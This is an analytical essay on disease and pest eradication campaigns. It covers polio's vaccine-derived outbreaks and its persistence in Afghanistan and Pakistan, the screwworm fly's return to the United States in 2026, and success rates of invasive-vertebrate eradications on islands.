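The main difference is that most people with polio never know they have it. The virus multiplies in the gut and spreads through faeces and contaminated water. It only occasionally enters the nervous system and destroys the cells that control muscles. Type 1, the only wild type left, paralyses about one in 200 of the unvaccinated people it infects. The others have a mild illness or no symptoms, but they can still pass the virus on.

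This rules out surveillance-containment as smallpox teams practised it. By the time a child is paralysed, the virus may have infected hundreds of others who can't be identified by sight. Polio teams therefore try to vaccinate every child under five across a region, several times a year. Laboratories look for the virus in sewage and in stool samples from children with sudden limb weakness. In autumn 2026, sewage samples from around Peshawar in Pakistan were still positive, according to IANS's *Polio continues to haunt Pakistan despite nationwide campaigns* (2026).

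### A vaccine that can cause outbreaks

The campaign's main tool is an oral vaccine made from live, weakened poliovirus. It is given as drops, which a volunteer with little training can do. The vaccine virus multiplies in a child's gut and produces immunity there, which makes the child less likely to spread wild virus later. The child also excretes the vaccine virus for a few weeks and can immunise other children nearby by infecting them with it.

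The vaccine virus soon dies out where most children are immune, but where many are not, it can pass from child to child for months and mutate. The weakened strains differ from wild virus by only a few important mutations, and they can lose those mutations as they spread. They then become vaccine-derived poliovirus, which can paralyse people and spread much as wild virus does.

The alternative is an injected vaccine made from killed virus, which cannot revert. It protects well against paralysis but gives much less immunity in the gut, so children who receive it can still catch and spread the virus. Health agencies need the live vaccine to end transmission, but they must eventually stop using it to eradicate polio.

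The polio campaign first tried withdrawing the type 2 part of the oral vaccine. Nobody had detected wild type 2 virus since 1999, and this part of the vaccine was causing most vaccine-derived outbreaks. In April and May 2016, 155 countries and territories switched to an oral vaccine containing only types 1 and 3. Planners assumed that existing type 2 outbreaks would soon end and that the injected vaccine would protect children from any that remained.

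Several type 2 outbreaks, some of them undetected, were still under way at the time of the switch. The injected vaccine was also in short supply. Children born after the switch had no gut immunity to type 2, so the number of susceptible children grew every year. Type 2 paralyses only about one in 2,000 of the people it infects, so its outbreaks were even harder to notice than those of type 1.

Health agencies responded with a live vaccine against type 2 alone. It ended many outbreaks, but when a campaign started late or missed too many children, virus from the vaccine spread into neighbouring areas and started new outbreaks. Vaccine-derived type 2 virus paralysed more than 1,000 people in 2020. In 2024 an independent evaluation commissioned by the polio programme called the switch a failure.

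Scientists had meanwhile redesigned the type 2 vaccine virus so that it would need more genetic changes to become dangerous. Countries began using the new vaccine, nOPV2, in March 2021. It reverts to a dangerous form much less often, although outbreaks in central Africa have been traced to it. Neither vaccine helps children whom vaccinators never reach, and an area with many such children can sustain an outbreak whichever vaccine neighbouring areas use.

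The switch could have worked if health agencies had first ended every type 2 outbreak, much as JP15 needed to clear the last infected herds. But the old vaccine would have kept causing outbreaks while they waited.

### Wild polio since 2024

Wild polio came close to disappearing in 2021, when countries recorded six cases in total. It is now endemic only in Pakistan and Afghanistan.

| Period | Afghanistan | Pakistan | Both |
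|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 25 | 74 | 99 |
| 2025 | 21 | 31 | 52 |
| 2026, to late August | 19 | 3 | 22 |
| 2026, to 25 October | 42 | 7 | 49 |
| 2026, to early November | 50 | 9 | 59 |

The August figures come from Herriman's *Polio cases rise in Afghanistan* (2026), and the October figures come from a WHO bulletin cited in ABC Color's *Los talibanes vacunan a 12,8 millones de niños contra la polio* (2026). The November figure of 50 Afghan cases is less certain because The Tribune's *Pakistan reports ninth polio case from Khyber Pakhtunkhwa* (2026) takes it from the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Pakistan had 11 cases by 1 December, according to IANS's *Pakistan reports 11th polio case in 2026 from Khyber Pakhtunkhwa* (2026).

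The count was low for the first part of 2026, mainly because Pakistan had so few cases, but then Afghanistan's count more than doubled in two months. Cases are also announced weeks after they begin. The six Afghan cases that health officials announced in late October had begun between 25 August and 9 September, according to Herriman's *Afghanistan reports 6 wild poliovius cases in past week* (2026). If one infection in 200 causes paralysis, 42 cases imply at least 8,400 infections. The true number is probably higher, because vaccinated children can carry the virus without risk of paralysis.

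During their insurgency, the Taliban restricted polio vaccination in areas they controlled and sometimes banned it. They allowed national campaigns again after taking power in August 2021, but have suspended house-to-house vaccination since October 2024. Parents must instead bring children to a mosque or another meeting point. WHO considers this an obstacle to reaching every child in the areas at highest risk.

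The Afghan campaign in September 2026 aimed to reach more than 12.7 million children under five, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan records 7 new polio cases, raising 2026 total to 32* (2026). At 95% coverage it would have missed about 640,000 of them, and at 85% about 1.9 million. Campaigns probably often miss the same children, such as newborns and those whose mothers cannot easily leave home, so further rounds at the same meeting points would still miss many of them.

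Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026) reports that Afghan officials blame the rise on the mass return of refugees from Pakistan. Returning families may well include unvaccinated children, and large movements of people spread the virus. But cases in Pakistan were falling, so returnees are unlikely to have brought most of the virus with them. The virus has evidently crossed the border in at least one direction, because samples from three children in Pakistan's Khyber district were genetically linked to strains circulating in Afghanistan.

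Pakistan still vaccinates door to door. Arab News' *Pakistan reports ninth polio case of 2026 as vaccination drive continues* (2026) describes a campaign that sent out more than 200,000 workers to reach 24 million children in a week. In the campaign's first days, gunmen killed two police officers on their way to guard vaccinators and abducted several polio workers. Nine of the country's 11 cases were in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, the north-western province where most of those attacks took place.

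Funding has also fallen. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative, the partnership that runs the campaign, planned to cut its 2026 budget by about 40% after donors reduced their aid. Donors pledged a further $1.9 billion in December 2025, which covered much of the shortfall. A cut of that size makes it harder to respond to an outbreak like Afghanistan's, but the ban on house-to-house vaccination began a year earlier, so a lack of money cannot be the main reason children there were missed.

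### Was the biology or the politics to blame?

Malaria and polio may both have been the wrong diseases to target. Malaria may spread too easily in Africa, and polio too often without symptoms, for any amount of money or cooperation to have made eradication possible. Alternatively, campaigners may have had adequate tools but lost access to people, run out of money or lost political support.

The Garki trial is strong evidence for the biological explanation of why malaria persisted in the African savanna, because even intensive use of the tools available in the 1970s did not stop transmission.

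The political explanation fits India and Sri Lanka better. Spraying had already reduced malaria there to very low levels, and the disease returned when supplies ran short or health services became less vigilant. China is another example, having eliminated malaria from most of its territory through careful case-finding by local health workers. Nájera and colleagues quote an observer who said it did so in "sensible semi-defiance of WHO dictates". A perfectly managed worldwide programme in 1955 would probably have cleared malaria from more of Asia and Latin America but still failed in much of Africa.

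Polio's record mostly supports the political explanation. Many experts thought northern India would be the last place to eliminate it, because crowding and poor sanitation helped the virus spread and the oral vaccine worked less well in children there. But vaccinators could reach those children again and again, and India had its last wild case in January 2011. The same vaccines have eliminated wild polio from every country except two, and both have areas where armed groups or governments have kept vaccinators out.

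Polio cases have recently fallen in Pakistan, where vaccinators go from door to door, and risen in Afghanistan, where they do not, but this is weaker evidence for house-to-house vaccination than it looks. Pakistan had 74 cases in 2024, when its workers were also going from door to door. The later fall may be partly due to that outbreak, which would have left many children immune. In Afghanistan, cases fell slightly in the first full year without house-to-house vaccination, then doubled in the second. This delay is consistent with the ban being responsible, since unvaccinated newborns take time to accumulate, but it does not prove it.

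Biology still affects how much political disruption a campaign can withstand. In Somalia, smallpox teams needed to reach people around a visible case and vaccinate them once. Polio teams need to reach nearly every young child several times a year, whether or not anyone nearby is ill. A two-week local ceasefire might have been long enough to end a smallpox outbreak, but it would allow only one round of polio vaccination.

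### Whether to stop at control

In 1939 the American malaria expert Mark Boyd wrote that "malaria control should not be a campaign, it should be a policy". He thought short bursts of effort could neither achieve nor maintain control. The planners of the 1955 eradication campaign took the opposite view, and a UNICEF official told his board that control and eradication were as different as night and day.

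Isao Arita, who had helped lead the smallpox campaign, and two colleagues argued in 2006 that the world should consider settling for control of polio, because the remaining cases were few, expensive to prevent, and in places where fighting and weak governments made eradication unlikely. They argued that the same money could prevent many more deaths from other causes. Their argument is now stronger in one respect, because polio paralyses so few people while malaria still kills more than half a million a year.

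The American analysts Kimberly Thompson and Radboud Duintjer Tebbens replied in 2007 that control would not stay cheap. Countries would either vaccinate less and have many more cases, or keep paying indefinitely for enough vaccination to prevent them. They also warned that if governments cut spending because there are few cases, cases rise, and governments then have to spend more than if they had persisted. Thailand's experience with malaria is a small example of this.

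The financial case for eradication depends on how long it takes and how likely it is to succeed. Suppose control costs $500 million a year forever, an eradication campaign costs $1 billion a year, and guarding against the disease's return costs $100 million a year. At a discount rate of 3%, certain success within ten years would cost an extra $4.3 billion in today's money and save about $9.9 billion. If eradication took 30 years, it would cost an extra $9.8 billion and save $5.5 billion. It would pay for itself only if it took less than about 20 years. A campaign with less than a 43% chance of success within ten years would also lose money on average, even if managers returned to control when it failed.

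These numbers are invented and leave out the value of preventing paralysis and death, but they show why repeated missed deadlines matter. The campaign's 38 years are a reason to doubt the next estimate of how many years remain. They are not in themselves a reason to stop, because money already spent on polio is irrelevant to that decision.

A failed eradication campaign can also leave disease control worse off than before. UNICEF and other agencies withdrew from malaria work after 1969. Many experienced specialists had left, and research had shrunk because people expected the disease to disappear. Critics had warned in 1955 that people would lose their immunity during the campaign and be vulnerable if protection lapsed. But the countries that eliminated malaria have had decades without it, and some might never have made the effort for a more modest goal.

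Each country can gain from eliminating malaria even if others fail, so malaria does not require the same choice as polio. Bed nets, treatment and surveillance are useful under either policy. *Some lessons for malaria from the Global Polio Eradication Initiative* reports that in 2020 a WHO advisory group unequivocally supported the goal of a malaria-free world, while experts still disagree about whether it is attainable in the foreseeable future. Without a deadline, a country such as Nigeria, which has almost a third of Africa's malaria deaths, can concentrate on reducing deaths first.

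## Campaigns against pests on continents

After the sterile-fly method eliminated screwworms from Curaçao, it cleared them from the United States, Mexico and Central America over about four decades. Since 2023 the fly has returned to most of that area, and the current campaign has fewer than half as many sterile flies as the earlier one had at its peak.

### From Florida to Panama

Screwworms die in cold winters, so before the campaign they overwintered in Florida, south Texas and Mexico and spread north each spring. Potter (2026), in *The Fall and Rise of Screwworm*, cites a 1935 government survey that found more than 1.2 million infestations and 180,000 dead livestock in Texas alone.

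The campaign against screwworms started in the south-eastern states because winter cold separated the flies in Florida from those in Texas. Infested livestock could still carry the fly in. *An Overview of the Components of AW-IPM Campaigns* (Mastrangelo and Welch, 2012) describes how the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) set up 13 inspection stations along the Mississippi and Pearl rivers in 1958. Inspectors unloaded every animal entering the eradication zone, sprayed it with insecticide and treated its wounds. The south-east was free of screwworms by 1959.

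Texas had no gap separating it from the screwworm flies in Mexico. Releases of sterile flies began in Texas in 1962, and most accounts say the United States eradicated the screwworm in 1966. But *Deconstructing the eradication of new world screwworm in North America* (Gutierrez, Ponti and Arias, 2019) lists further outbreaks in 1968, 1972, 1975–76 and 1978, after winds had carried flies north from Mexico. Ranchers reported 95,600 cases in 1972, although the programme released about 1,890 sterile flies per case. The last locally acquired case was in 1982.

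Defending the US border permanently would have meant releasing flies along 3,100 kilometres. The border between Panama and Colombia is only about 340 kilometres long, so it made sense to eradicate screwworms from the area in between and defend that border instead. Mexico was free of screwworms by 1991, according to *Morphological and Molecular Characterizations of Cochliomyia hominivorax*, and the campaign reached southern Panama in the late 1990s. It cost more than $750 million in total and saved an estimated $1.3 billion a year.

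From the early 2000s, a joint US-Panamanian commission dropped millions of sterile flies a week over the Darién Gap, the forest between Panama and Colombia. The fly remained common in South America, so the releases had to continue indefinitely. By the standards of disease campaigns, this was elimination rather than eradication.

### Sterile flies or cold winters?

Sterile flies may get too much of the credit for clearing Texas. Gutierrez and colleagues looked for factors that predicted the number of US cases each year. Cold weather and low rainfall in the previous year were associated with fewer cases, and together they explained about 63% of the variation. The number of sterile flies released had no significant effect. However, managers used case reports to decide where to send flies, and if they also released more flies in bad years, this comparison would hide the benefit.

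One critic, Readshaw, argued in the 1980s that a run of cold years from 1976 to 1980 had suppressed the fly and that outbreaks would resume once the weather improved. The weather improved, and based on the earlier pattern, Gutierrez and colleagues would have expected large outbreaks in 1991, 2007, 2009 and 2010, but none occurred. Cold also cannot explain how the fly disappeared from the lowlands of southern Mexico and Central America. Most likely, the cold years left so few wild flies in Texas that sterile ones greatly outnumbered them and could eliminate those that remained.

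The releases were very inefficient. In simulations of Tuxtla Gutiérrez in southern Mexico, 23 sterile flies per square kilometre every two weeks were enough for eradication if they competed perfectly and landed near wild females. The real programme released 772 per square kilometre every two weeks, about 34 times as many. After adjusting for mating success, Gutierrez and colleagues put the average effectiveness of releases at about 1.7%. They think dropping flies in the wrong places reduced effectiveness more than weak competition for mates did. These figures are rough because nobody measured either effect directly.

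### How the barrier failed

Panama declared an emergency in July 2023 after a surge of screwworm infestations in livestock. *Of cattle and humans*, a review of the outbreak, describes the fly's spread to Costa Rica, Nicaragua, Honduras and Guatemala over the following year. By early 2025 it was infesting people and pets as far north as southern Mexico. On 3 June 2026, USDA APHIS's *USDA Confirms Presence of New World Screwworm in the United States* announced that a three-week-old calf in Zavala County, Texas, had larvae around its navel. In under three years, the fly had spread about 3,000 kilometres north through territory that the eradication campaign had taken more than 30 years to clear from north to south.

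Exactly why the barrier failed is unclear. FAO lists increased animal movement, illegal livestock trade, environmental pressures and gaps in surveillance as factors, according to KEDT's *Screwworm cases surpass 190 in U.S. as November infestations surge* (2026).

The speed of the advance suggests that people moved infested animals. Female screwworms typically travel about three kilometres in warm, humid places with plenty of animals. At that distance per generation, with 20 days to a generation, the fly would have needed about 55 years to get from Panama to Texas. Even at 20 kilometres per generation, it would have needed eight years. Gutierrez and colleagues cite wind-assisted journeys of 300 kilometres in dry country, so US Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins exaggerated when she said "These flies do not fly to new areas on their own", as quoted in Texas Public Radio's *Here's what officials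 are doing to stop the spread* (2026).

Vet Times' *USDA screwworm response blasted after Texas case confirmed* (2026) reports that the Trump administration cut programmes to monitor and contain screwworms in Central America soon after taking office in January 2025. The cuts may have weakened the later response, but the fly had escaped containment about 18 months before the cuts.

Mexico recorded 899 human screwworm infestations and ten deaths between April 2025 and 21 November 2026, according to Excélsior's *Suman 899 casos de miasis en humanos por gusano barrenador en México*. Only two of its 32 states had no human cases.

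### A quiet summer and a bad November

After the first Texas case, officials restricted animal movements within about 20 kilometres and stepped up releases of sterile flies. They had already placed more than 8,000 traps along the border. Few new cases appeared in August and September.

| Period in 2026 | Confirmed US animal infestations |
|---|---|
| June and July | 44 |
| August | 4 |
| September | 3 |
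| October | 36 |
| November, to the 29th | 104 |
| Total | 191 |

The August and September figures come from Marfa Public Radio's *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* (2026), and the later ones come from KEDT. The figure for June and July is the total minus the others.

Sonja Swiger, an entomologist at Texas A&M, thinks the summer lull, which looked like successful containment, occurred because the weather was too hot and dry for the fly. Heat alone is a doubtful explanation, since cases in the 1972 outbreak peaked in August, and Gutierrez and colleagues say summer temperatures do not usually limit the fly. Drought is more plausible because outbreaks tended to follow wet years. Sterile flies may also have helped, but nobody can say how much without an untreated area for comparison.

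Monthly screwworm cases nearly tripled between October and November, equivalent to doubling about every 20 days. Under ideal conditions, a screwworm population can double in about 14 days. Animals arriving from Mexico or better reporting may also explain some of the increase. Arizona had its first case of the year in October, after two hurricanes brought rain to the south of the state, according to KJZZ's *As New World screwworm spreads, Arizona's weather is playing a role* (2026).

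At the end of November, 97 of the 191 screwworm infestations were active. Gibbs (2026) explains in *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest* that officials call a case inactive once the individual animal needs no further measures, so the surrounding area may still have flies. Case counts can also miss most infestations. An outbreak in Texas five decades ago affected nearly 1.5 million cattle, according to The Spokesman-Review's *US's screwworm fix is still a year away, risking more spread*, but ranchers reported fewer than 100,000 cases even in the worst year of that period.

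Winter will kill some of the flies. Arizona's state veterinarian says three days below about 9°C would kill them, but southern Arizona has historically been warm enough for them to survive. Officials are more worried about Florida and California, where the fly could breed all winter.

USDA has been reopening the border to Mexican cattle one port at a time since August (USDA APHIS, 2026). According to The Daily Beast's *Flesh-Eating Parasite Cases Triple in Terrifying Surge*, some ranchers want imports stopped again because Mexico has more than 1,500 active cases, but USDA has refused. The surge followed both the first reopenings and the change in the weather, so its timing is weak evidence that the reopenings caused it.

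### Why there are too few sterile flies

Two plants, in Panama and Mexico, now produce about 200 million sterile screwworm flies a week. The earlier campaign had up to 500 million a week at its peak. At 386 flies per square kilometre, the rate once used in Mexico, 200 million flies would cover about 520,000 square kilometres and 500 million would cover 1.3 million. Neither number would be enough to cover Texas and Mexico, which together have an area of about 2.7 million square kilometres.

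Managers therefore have to choose which places to leave uncovered. In June, Texas's agriculture commissioner, Sid Miller, compared moving releases from one area to another to squeezing the middle of a balloon. Rollins said the same month that the United States could contain the fly but would need a couple of hundred million more sterile flies a week to eradicate it. In the autumn, USDA moved some releases from Texas towards Arizona and New Mexico, and more cases then appeared in south Texas. By November, the outbreak had spread across three states.

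The extra capacity was gone because the campaign had succeeded. A plant in south Texas closed in 1981, and one in southern Mexico that had produced up to 500 million flies a week closed about three decades later. The plant in Panama normally made about 20 million a week, enough to maintain a narrow barrier but not to fight an outbreak across several countries.

A new plant takes years to plan and build. It needs rooms that fertile flies cannot escape from, radiation equipment, trained staff and a large breeding colony. USDA broke ground on one at Moore Air Base in south Texas in April 2026, 33 months after Panama's emergency declaration and two months before the first Texas case. In June USDA expected production to begin in November 2027. It now expects to open the plant in April 2027, but output will take time to reach the planned maximum of 300 million flies a week. Sandra Leyendecker,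 a regional director at the Texas Animal Health Commission, hopes there will be enough flies by late 2027.

In tropical field studies, screwworm populations doubled every 54 to 139 days. At those rates, an unchecked population would grow between sixfold and a hundredfold during a year's delay, and the programme would then need far more sterile flies than at the start.

Some spare capacity was worth keeping, even though a large plant on standby would have looked wasteful for most of the past three decades. If the plant had cost $50 million a year, and losing the cleared area costs $1.3 billion a year for ten years, the plant would have been worth paying for if it reduced the chance of such a loss by just 0.4 percentage points a year. The $50 million is invented, but the real cost would have to be far higher to change the conclusion.

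### Bait and male-only strains

Miller wants USDA to use poisoned bait alongside sterile flies. USDA's Scott Hutchins agrees that such a lure is important, but says the one in the system Miller suggested attracts every fly in the area.

The earlier campaign used such bait extensively. When an outbreak in the Davis Mountains of Texas continued despite releases of sterile flies in 1978, aircraft dropped pellets of attractant, dried blood, sugar and insecticide over 518 square kilometres, and the number of screwworms fell by 72 to 95%. According to Mastrangelo and Welch, the programme later used pellets in more than 50 areas, and four or fewer applications were usually enough.

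Hutchins is right that the bait is indiscriminate. Researchers found insects of 168 species near the pellets, and almost half of the insects were from a single species of related fly. But the researchers did not consider any of the species to be important beneficial insects, and they expected insects from outside the baited area to replace those killed.

As with the melon flies on Okinawa, bait should make later sterile releases more effective. If it kills 80% of the wild flies, the same release provides ten sterile males per wild male instead of two, and with fivefold growth R falls from 1.7 to 0.45. The bait has to come first because it kills sterile flies too.

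The existing plants could also produce more males if they stopped raising females, which do nothing to suppress the wild population. *A transgenic male-only strain of the New World screwworm* describes a genetically modified strain, and USDA said in June 2026 that a new male-only strain could double production. Better placement could help even more. If it raised the effectiveness of releases from 1.7% to 4.3%, 200 million flies a week would have about the same effect as 500 million at the lower rate.

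### A malaria mosquito in Brazil

*Anopheles gambiae*, an African mosquito that spreads malaria very efficiently, reached the Brazilian port of Natal in about 1930, probably on a fast ship from Senegal. Health workers cleared it from the city, but it had already spread along the coast. In 1938 it caused an epidemic that killed about 14,000 people.

Fred Soper of the Rockefeller Foundation then led a campaign with roughly 4,000 workers. The workers treated pools with an arsenic compound that killed larvae and sprayed houses and passing vehicles with insecticide. By the end of 1940 they could no longer find the mosquito, and it has not re-established itself.

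Soper's teams started nine or ten years after the mosquito arrived, when it occupied about 54,000 square kilometres. Dry country surrounded much of that area, and in the dry season the mosquito retreated to river valleys and waterholes. Its larvae lived in open, sunlit pools near houses, where inspectors could easily find them. Later DNA tests on preserved specimens identified it as *Anopheles arabiensis*, a close relative of *Anopheles gambiae* that does well in dry places.

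Mosquitoes of the same group continued to transmit malaria at Garki in Nigeria despite intensive spraying. They were native there and abundant in the surrounding savanna. Soper's success helped persuade health officials that worldwide malaria eradication was possible, but it showed only that a recent invader could be removed from one dry region.

### Coypu and muskrats in Britain

Muskrats escaped from British fur farms in the late 1920s and settled in a few separate river valleys. In 1932 Parliament banned keeping them without a licence, and by the end of the decade government trappers had removed them all, after catching more than 4,000. In mainland Europe, the descendants of five muskrats released near Prague in 1905 spread across much of the continent and remain there.

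Coypu escaped at about the same time, but Britain did not commit to eradicating them until 1981. By then they had lived in the wetlands of eastern England for half a century, and years of trapping had only controlled their numbers. The trappers also had little incentive to finish, since catching the last coypu would put them out of work.

The new campaign employed 24 trappers for up to ten years and promised them a bonus for finishing early, which started at three years' pay and shrank the longer they took. They finished by 1989. Biologists had studied the population for years and could estimate how much trapping eradication would take. Coypu stay near water and leave obvious tracks and droppings, so trappers knew where to look.

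The coypus' slow spread helped the campaign, as did the sea, which kept new ones out. The campaign shows that eradication can still succeed after a late start if the target stays in a limited area.

### Fire ants in the United States and Australia

Red imported fire ants from South America arrived in Mobile, Alabama, in the 1930s. They had spread across several southern states by 1957, when the US government launched its campaign against them. The government planned to treat about eight million hectares. Aircraft dropped insecticides that killed birds and other wildlife. The programme later switched to a poisoned bait called mirex, which regulators banned in the 1970s because of its environmental effects.

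The treatments also killed native ants that competed with fire ants. Newly mated queens flew in from untreated land and founded colonies on the cleared ground. A new nest may be invisible for months before it grows into a conspicuous mound. The infested area kept growing throughout the campaign, and fire ants now occupy most of the American South.

Australia found fire ants in Brisbane in 2001, probably several years after they arrived. It has since eradicated several separate infestations, including one at the port of Brisbane and another at Gladstone. Those infestations were small enough for teams to treat completely before queens spread further.

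The main infestation around Brisbane has been much harder to remove. By 2025 it covered more than 800,000 hectares, and ants had also turned up in New South Wales and at a coal mine hundreds of kilometres to the north. The current plan provides A$593 million for 2023 to 2027, or about A$150 million a year, less than the A$200 million to A$300 million a year that a 2021 review recommended. Teams are working inwards from the edge of the infested area and aim to finish by 2032. The ants' slow spread makes eradication more plausible than it was in the American campaign, but each new nest found outside the boundary adds land to search and treat.

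### New Zealand's plan for 2050

In 2016 New Zealand announced Predator Free 2050, a plan to remove rats, possums, stoats, ferrets and weasels from the entire country. The government added feral cats in 2025. These animals have lived in New Zealand for more than a century and occupy most of its 27 million hectares.

The sea surrounds New Zealand, but its main islands are far too large to bait in a few days. Project teams therefore clear smaller areas, such as the Miramar Peninsula in Wellington. Each cleared area needs staff and traps to keep pests out until the neighbouring areas are clear too. James Russell and his colleagues estimated in 2015 that clearing the whole country would cost NZ$9 billion over 50 years.

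The plan also depends on tools that do not yet exist. One of its goals for 2025 was a scientific breakthrough that could eradicate at least one of the predators from the mainland, but no such method is in use. In 2025 the government decided to close the state company that had funded many of the projects and move its work to the Department of Conservation. The case of Russell's rat suggests that finding the last animals will be the hardest part.

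### Can continental pests be eradicated?

| Target | Was the area bounded? | Time established before the campaign | Could searchers find it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Anopheles gambiae*, Brazil | Partly, by dry country | 9 years | Yes, in open pools | Eradication |
| Muskrat, Britain | Yes, by sea | A few years | Yes | Eradication |
| Coypu, Britain | Yes, by sea | 50 years | Yes | Eradication |
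| Screwworm, North and Central America | Only at Panama, by constant releases | Over a century | Yes in livestock, less so in wildlife | Cleared, then reinvasion |
| Fire ant, United States | No | About 20 years | Mature nests only | Failure |
| Fire ant, Queensland | No | Probably several years | Mature nests only | Unfinished |
| Predators, New Zealand | Yes, by sea | Over a century | Poorly when scarce | Unfinished |

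Some pests can be eradicated on continents, since Soper's teams removed a mosquito from mainland South America. The British cases are weaker evidence, because Britain is an island, though a large one. The screwworm campaign proves that people can clear even a long-established pest from an area of continental size, but not that they can do so permanently.

A pest will return to a cleared part of a continent unless something keeps it out. In Brazil, dry country helped to prevent reinvasion. Panama's barrier required weekly releases of sterile flies, and the security of the cleared area depended on those releases and on checks on cattle.

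An early start helps mainly because the infested area is still small, as with Australia's smaller fire ant infestations. The coypu had fifty years to spread before the campaign against it began, but it had not spread far. With only seven campaigns, chosen because they differ, it is impossible to say how much each factor matters.

A clearance can be worthwhile even if it eventually fails. The screwworm campaign saved $1.3 billion a year, or more than $30 billion over the roughly 25 years before the barrier broke. That was about 40 times the cost of clearing the fly.

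## What large comparisons of eradication attempts show

Several research groups have compiled databases of hundreds of eradication attempts, most of which were far smaller than the campaigns on continents. The success rates in these databases range from about half for weeds, plant diseases and invertebrates to nearly nine in ten for vertebrates on islands. Some of that difference comes from how the researchers counted.

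### Vertebrates on islands

The largest collection of eradication attempts is the Database of Island Invasive Species Eradications, which covers only vertebrates other than fish (Holmes and colleagues, 2019). *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication* (Spatz, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) analyses 1,550 attempts from it, made on 998 islands between 1872 and 2019. Clearing rats and cats from the same island counts as two attempts. Managers declared the target gone in 1,081 cases and failed to remove it in 146, a success rate of 88% among those 1,227 attempts.

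That rate leaves out 167 attempts in which managers cleared the island but the species later came back from elsewhere. Counting those as failures lowers the rate to 78%. Rats account for 135 of them, and the success rate for rat eradications falls from 88% to 72%. Spatz and colleagues also leave out attempts that managers abandoned partway. Their other totals imply that there were at most 66 of these, and counting them all as failures would lower the overall rate from 88% to 84%.

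| Target | Successes and failures | Success rate | Later reinvasions | Median size of islands cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rats | 619 | 88% | 135 | 10 hectares |
| Goats and other hoofed animals, except pigs | 163 | 92% | 4 | 510 hectares |
| Cats | 92 | 87% | 5 | 260 hectares |
| Rabbits and hares | 81 | 91% | 1 | 90 hectares |
| House mice | 70 | 73% | 7 | 60 hectares |
| Dogs and foxes | 66 | 89% | 2 | 3,500 hectares |
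| Stoats, weasels, mink and mongooses | 51 | 96% | 7 | 80 hectares |
| Pigs | 26 | 92% | 1 | 1,070 hectares |

Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the gap between rats and mice probably isn't. Mice have smaller home ranges than rats, so gaps in the bait are more likely to leave some alive. Killing a mouse also takes more poison relative to its weight.

Spatz and colleagues give island sizes only for the successes, so their figures cannot show how the success rate changes with size. Most of the successes were on small islands. The median island cleared of rats was about as big as Motuhoropapa, where one rat with a radio collar evaded every trap. All 545 successful rat eradications together covered about 95,000 hectares, roughly an eighth of the area that fire ants have infested around Brisbane.

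On inhabited islands, 82% of attempts succeeded, compared with about 89% on uninhabited ones. *Factors associated with rodent eradication failure* (Holmes, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015) cites a comparison of 516 rat eradications in which 81% of attempts in the tropics succeeded, compared with 92% elsewhere, so failure was more than twice as common in the tropics.

Only 26 of the 1,550 attempts took place before 1950. Attempts became more frequent from the 1950s, when hunters began clearing goats and other livestock from islands, and again from the 1980s, when poisoning rodents became routine. The number of attempts per year peaked in the mid-2000s, but the area treated each year has kept growing as managers have moved on to larger islands and inhabited ones. The success rate has stayed close to 88%, rising slightly between the 1980s and the mid-2000s. If the targets were getting harder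 over that time, a flat success rate would mean the methods were improving.

### Two success rates in the French Pacific

*Invasive rodent eradications in French Pacific islands* (Weiss, Brescia and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 85 attempts on 77 islands between 1982 and 2022. It counted an attempt as successful if monitoring at least two years later found no rodents. The success rate was 90% in New Caledonia and Wallis but only 56% in French Polynesia.

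The islands in French Polynesia were larger than those in New Caledonia and Wallis, which were all under 60 hectares. The choice of poison explains little of the gap in success between territories, because 97% of the operations used the same one. Climate also explains little, since all these territories lie almost entirely in the tropics. Protection against reinvasion was often poor, but this is also an unlikely explanation, because 76% of operations in New Caledonia, which was in the more successful group, had no plan for it. Weiss and colleagues also call for more rigorous protocols, more reliable data and stronger local organisations.

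The two-year rule makes these rates hard to compare with the 88%. If a rat swims ashore and breeds a year after an operation that killed every rat, the attempt counts as a failure under Weiss and colleagues' rule, while Spatz and colleagues would leave it out of their calculation. Some of the French Polynesian failures may therefore be reinvasions, and some of New Caledonia's successes may not last.

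### Bait in every home range

*A lesson for planning rodent eradications* (Samaniego and colleagues, 2022) explains that a rodent operation has to put attractive bait in every animal's territory and keep it there until every animal has eaten a lethal dose. The usual poison, brodifacoum, stops blood from clotting. It takes days to kill, so rodents do not learn to associate the bait with illness. Helicopters spread pellets over the whole island, normally twice, a few weeks apart. On temperate islands, teams do this in winter, when there are fewer rodents. Workers bait buildings by hand.

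Eradicating a larger population requires a more reliable method. If each rat independently has a chance s of surviving, the chance that none of N rats survives is (1 − s)^N. On Henderson Island in 2011, about 70 of some 75,000 rats survived, or roughly one in 1,000. An island of ten hectares with the same density of rats would have about 175, and the same survival rate would give an 85% chance of leaving none alive. A 90% chance of clearing Henderson would have required a survival rate of about one in 700,000.

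This calculation is too pessimistic about large islands. It implies that a method that usually works on the median rat island could be hopeless on a large one, but in 2001 New Zealand cleared rats from Campbell Island, which is more than twice the size of Henderson. Rats that survive an attempt probably tend to do so for a shared reason, such as a strip the helicopter missed or a local glut of fruit. Without such a problem, there may be no survivors, however big the island is.

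### Henderson Island, 2011

Independent reviews found no flaws in the Henderson operation, but could not rule out that rats had arrived by boat afterwards. Amos and colleagues tested this possibility by comparing DNA from 50 rats caught before the baiting, 83 caught after it, and others from islands across the region. The nearest of these islands, Pitcairn, is about 200 kilometres from Henderson.

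The later rats must have descended from survivors, because they resembled Henderson's earlier rats more than Pitcairn's and were about as genetically diverse as those earlier rats. A few stowaways would have founded a much more uniform population.

The estimate of 60 to 80 survivors came from the same DNA. The fewer animals breed, the more the frequencies of gene variants shift by chance. A variant with a frequency of 30% would typically shift by about 14 percentage points if five animals bred, by five points if 50 did, and by one or two if 500 did. The shifts on Henderson matched those expected from about 50 breeding animals, and in most mammals the total population is somewhat larger than the number that breed.

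Half a pellet was enough to kill an average rat, and the helicopters had dropped hundreds of pellets per rat. Amos and colleagues suggest that some survivors may have found pellets but preferred natural food. Teams try to bait when natural food is scarce, but this is harder in warm climates. They may also have to commit to a date months ahead.

A similar test on Canada's Bischof Islands gave the opposite result. Rats were present again after a 2011 eradication attempt, and *Rattus population genomics across the Haida Gwaii archipelago* traces most of them to neighbouring Lyell Island. Without such a test, managers may record survivors as reinvaders, or reinvaders as survivors. If 40 of the 167 reinvasions in the island database were really failed eradications, the success rate would be 85% instead of 88%.

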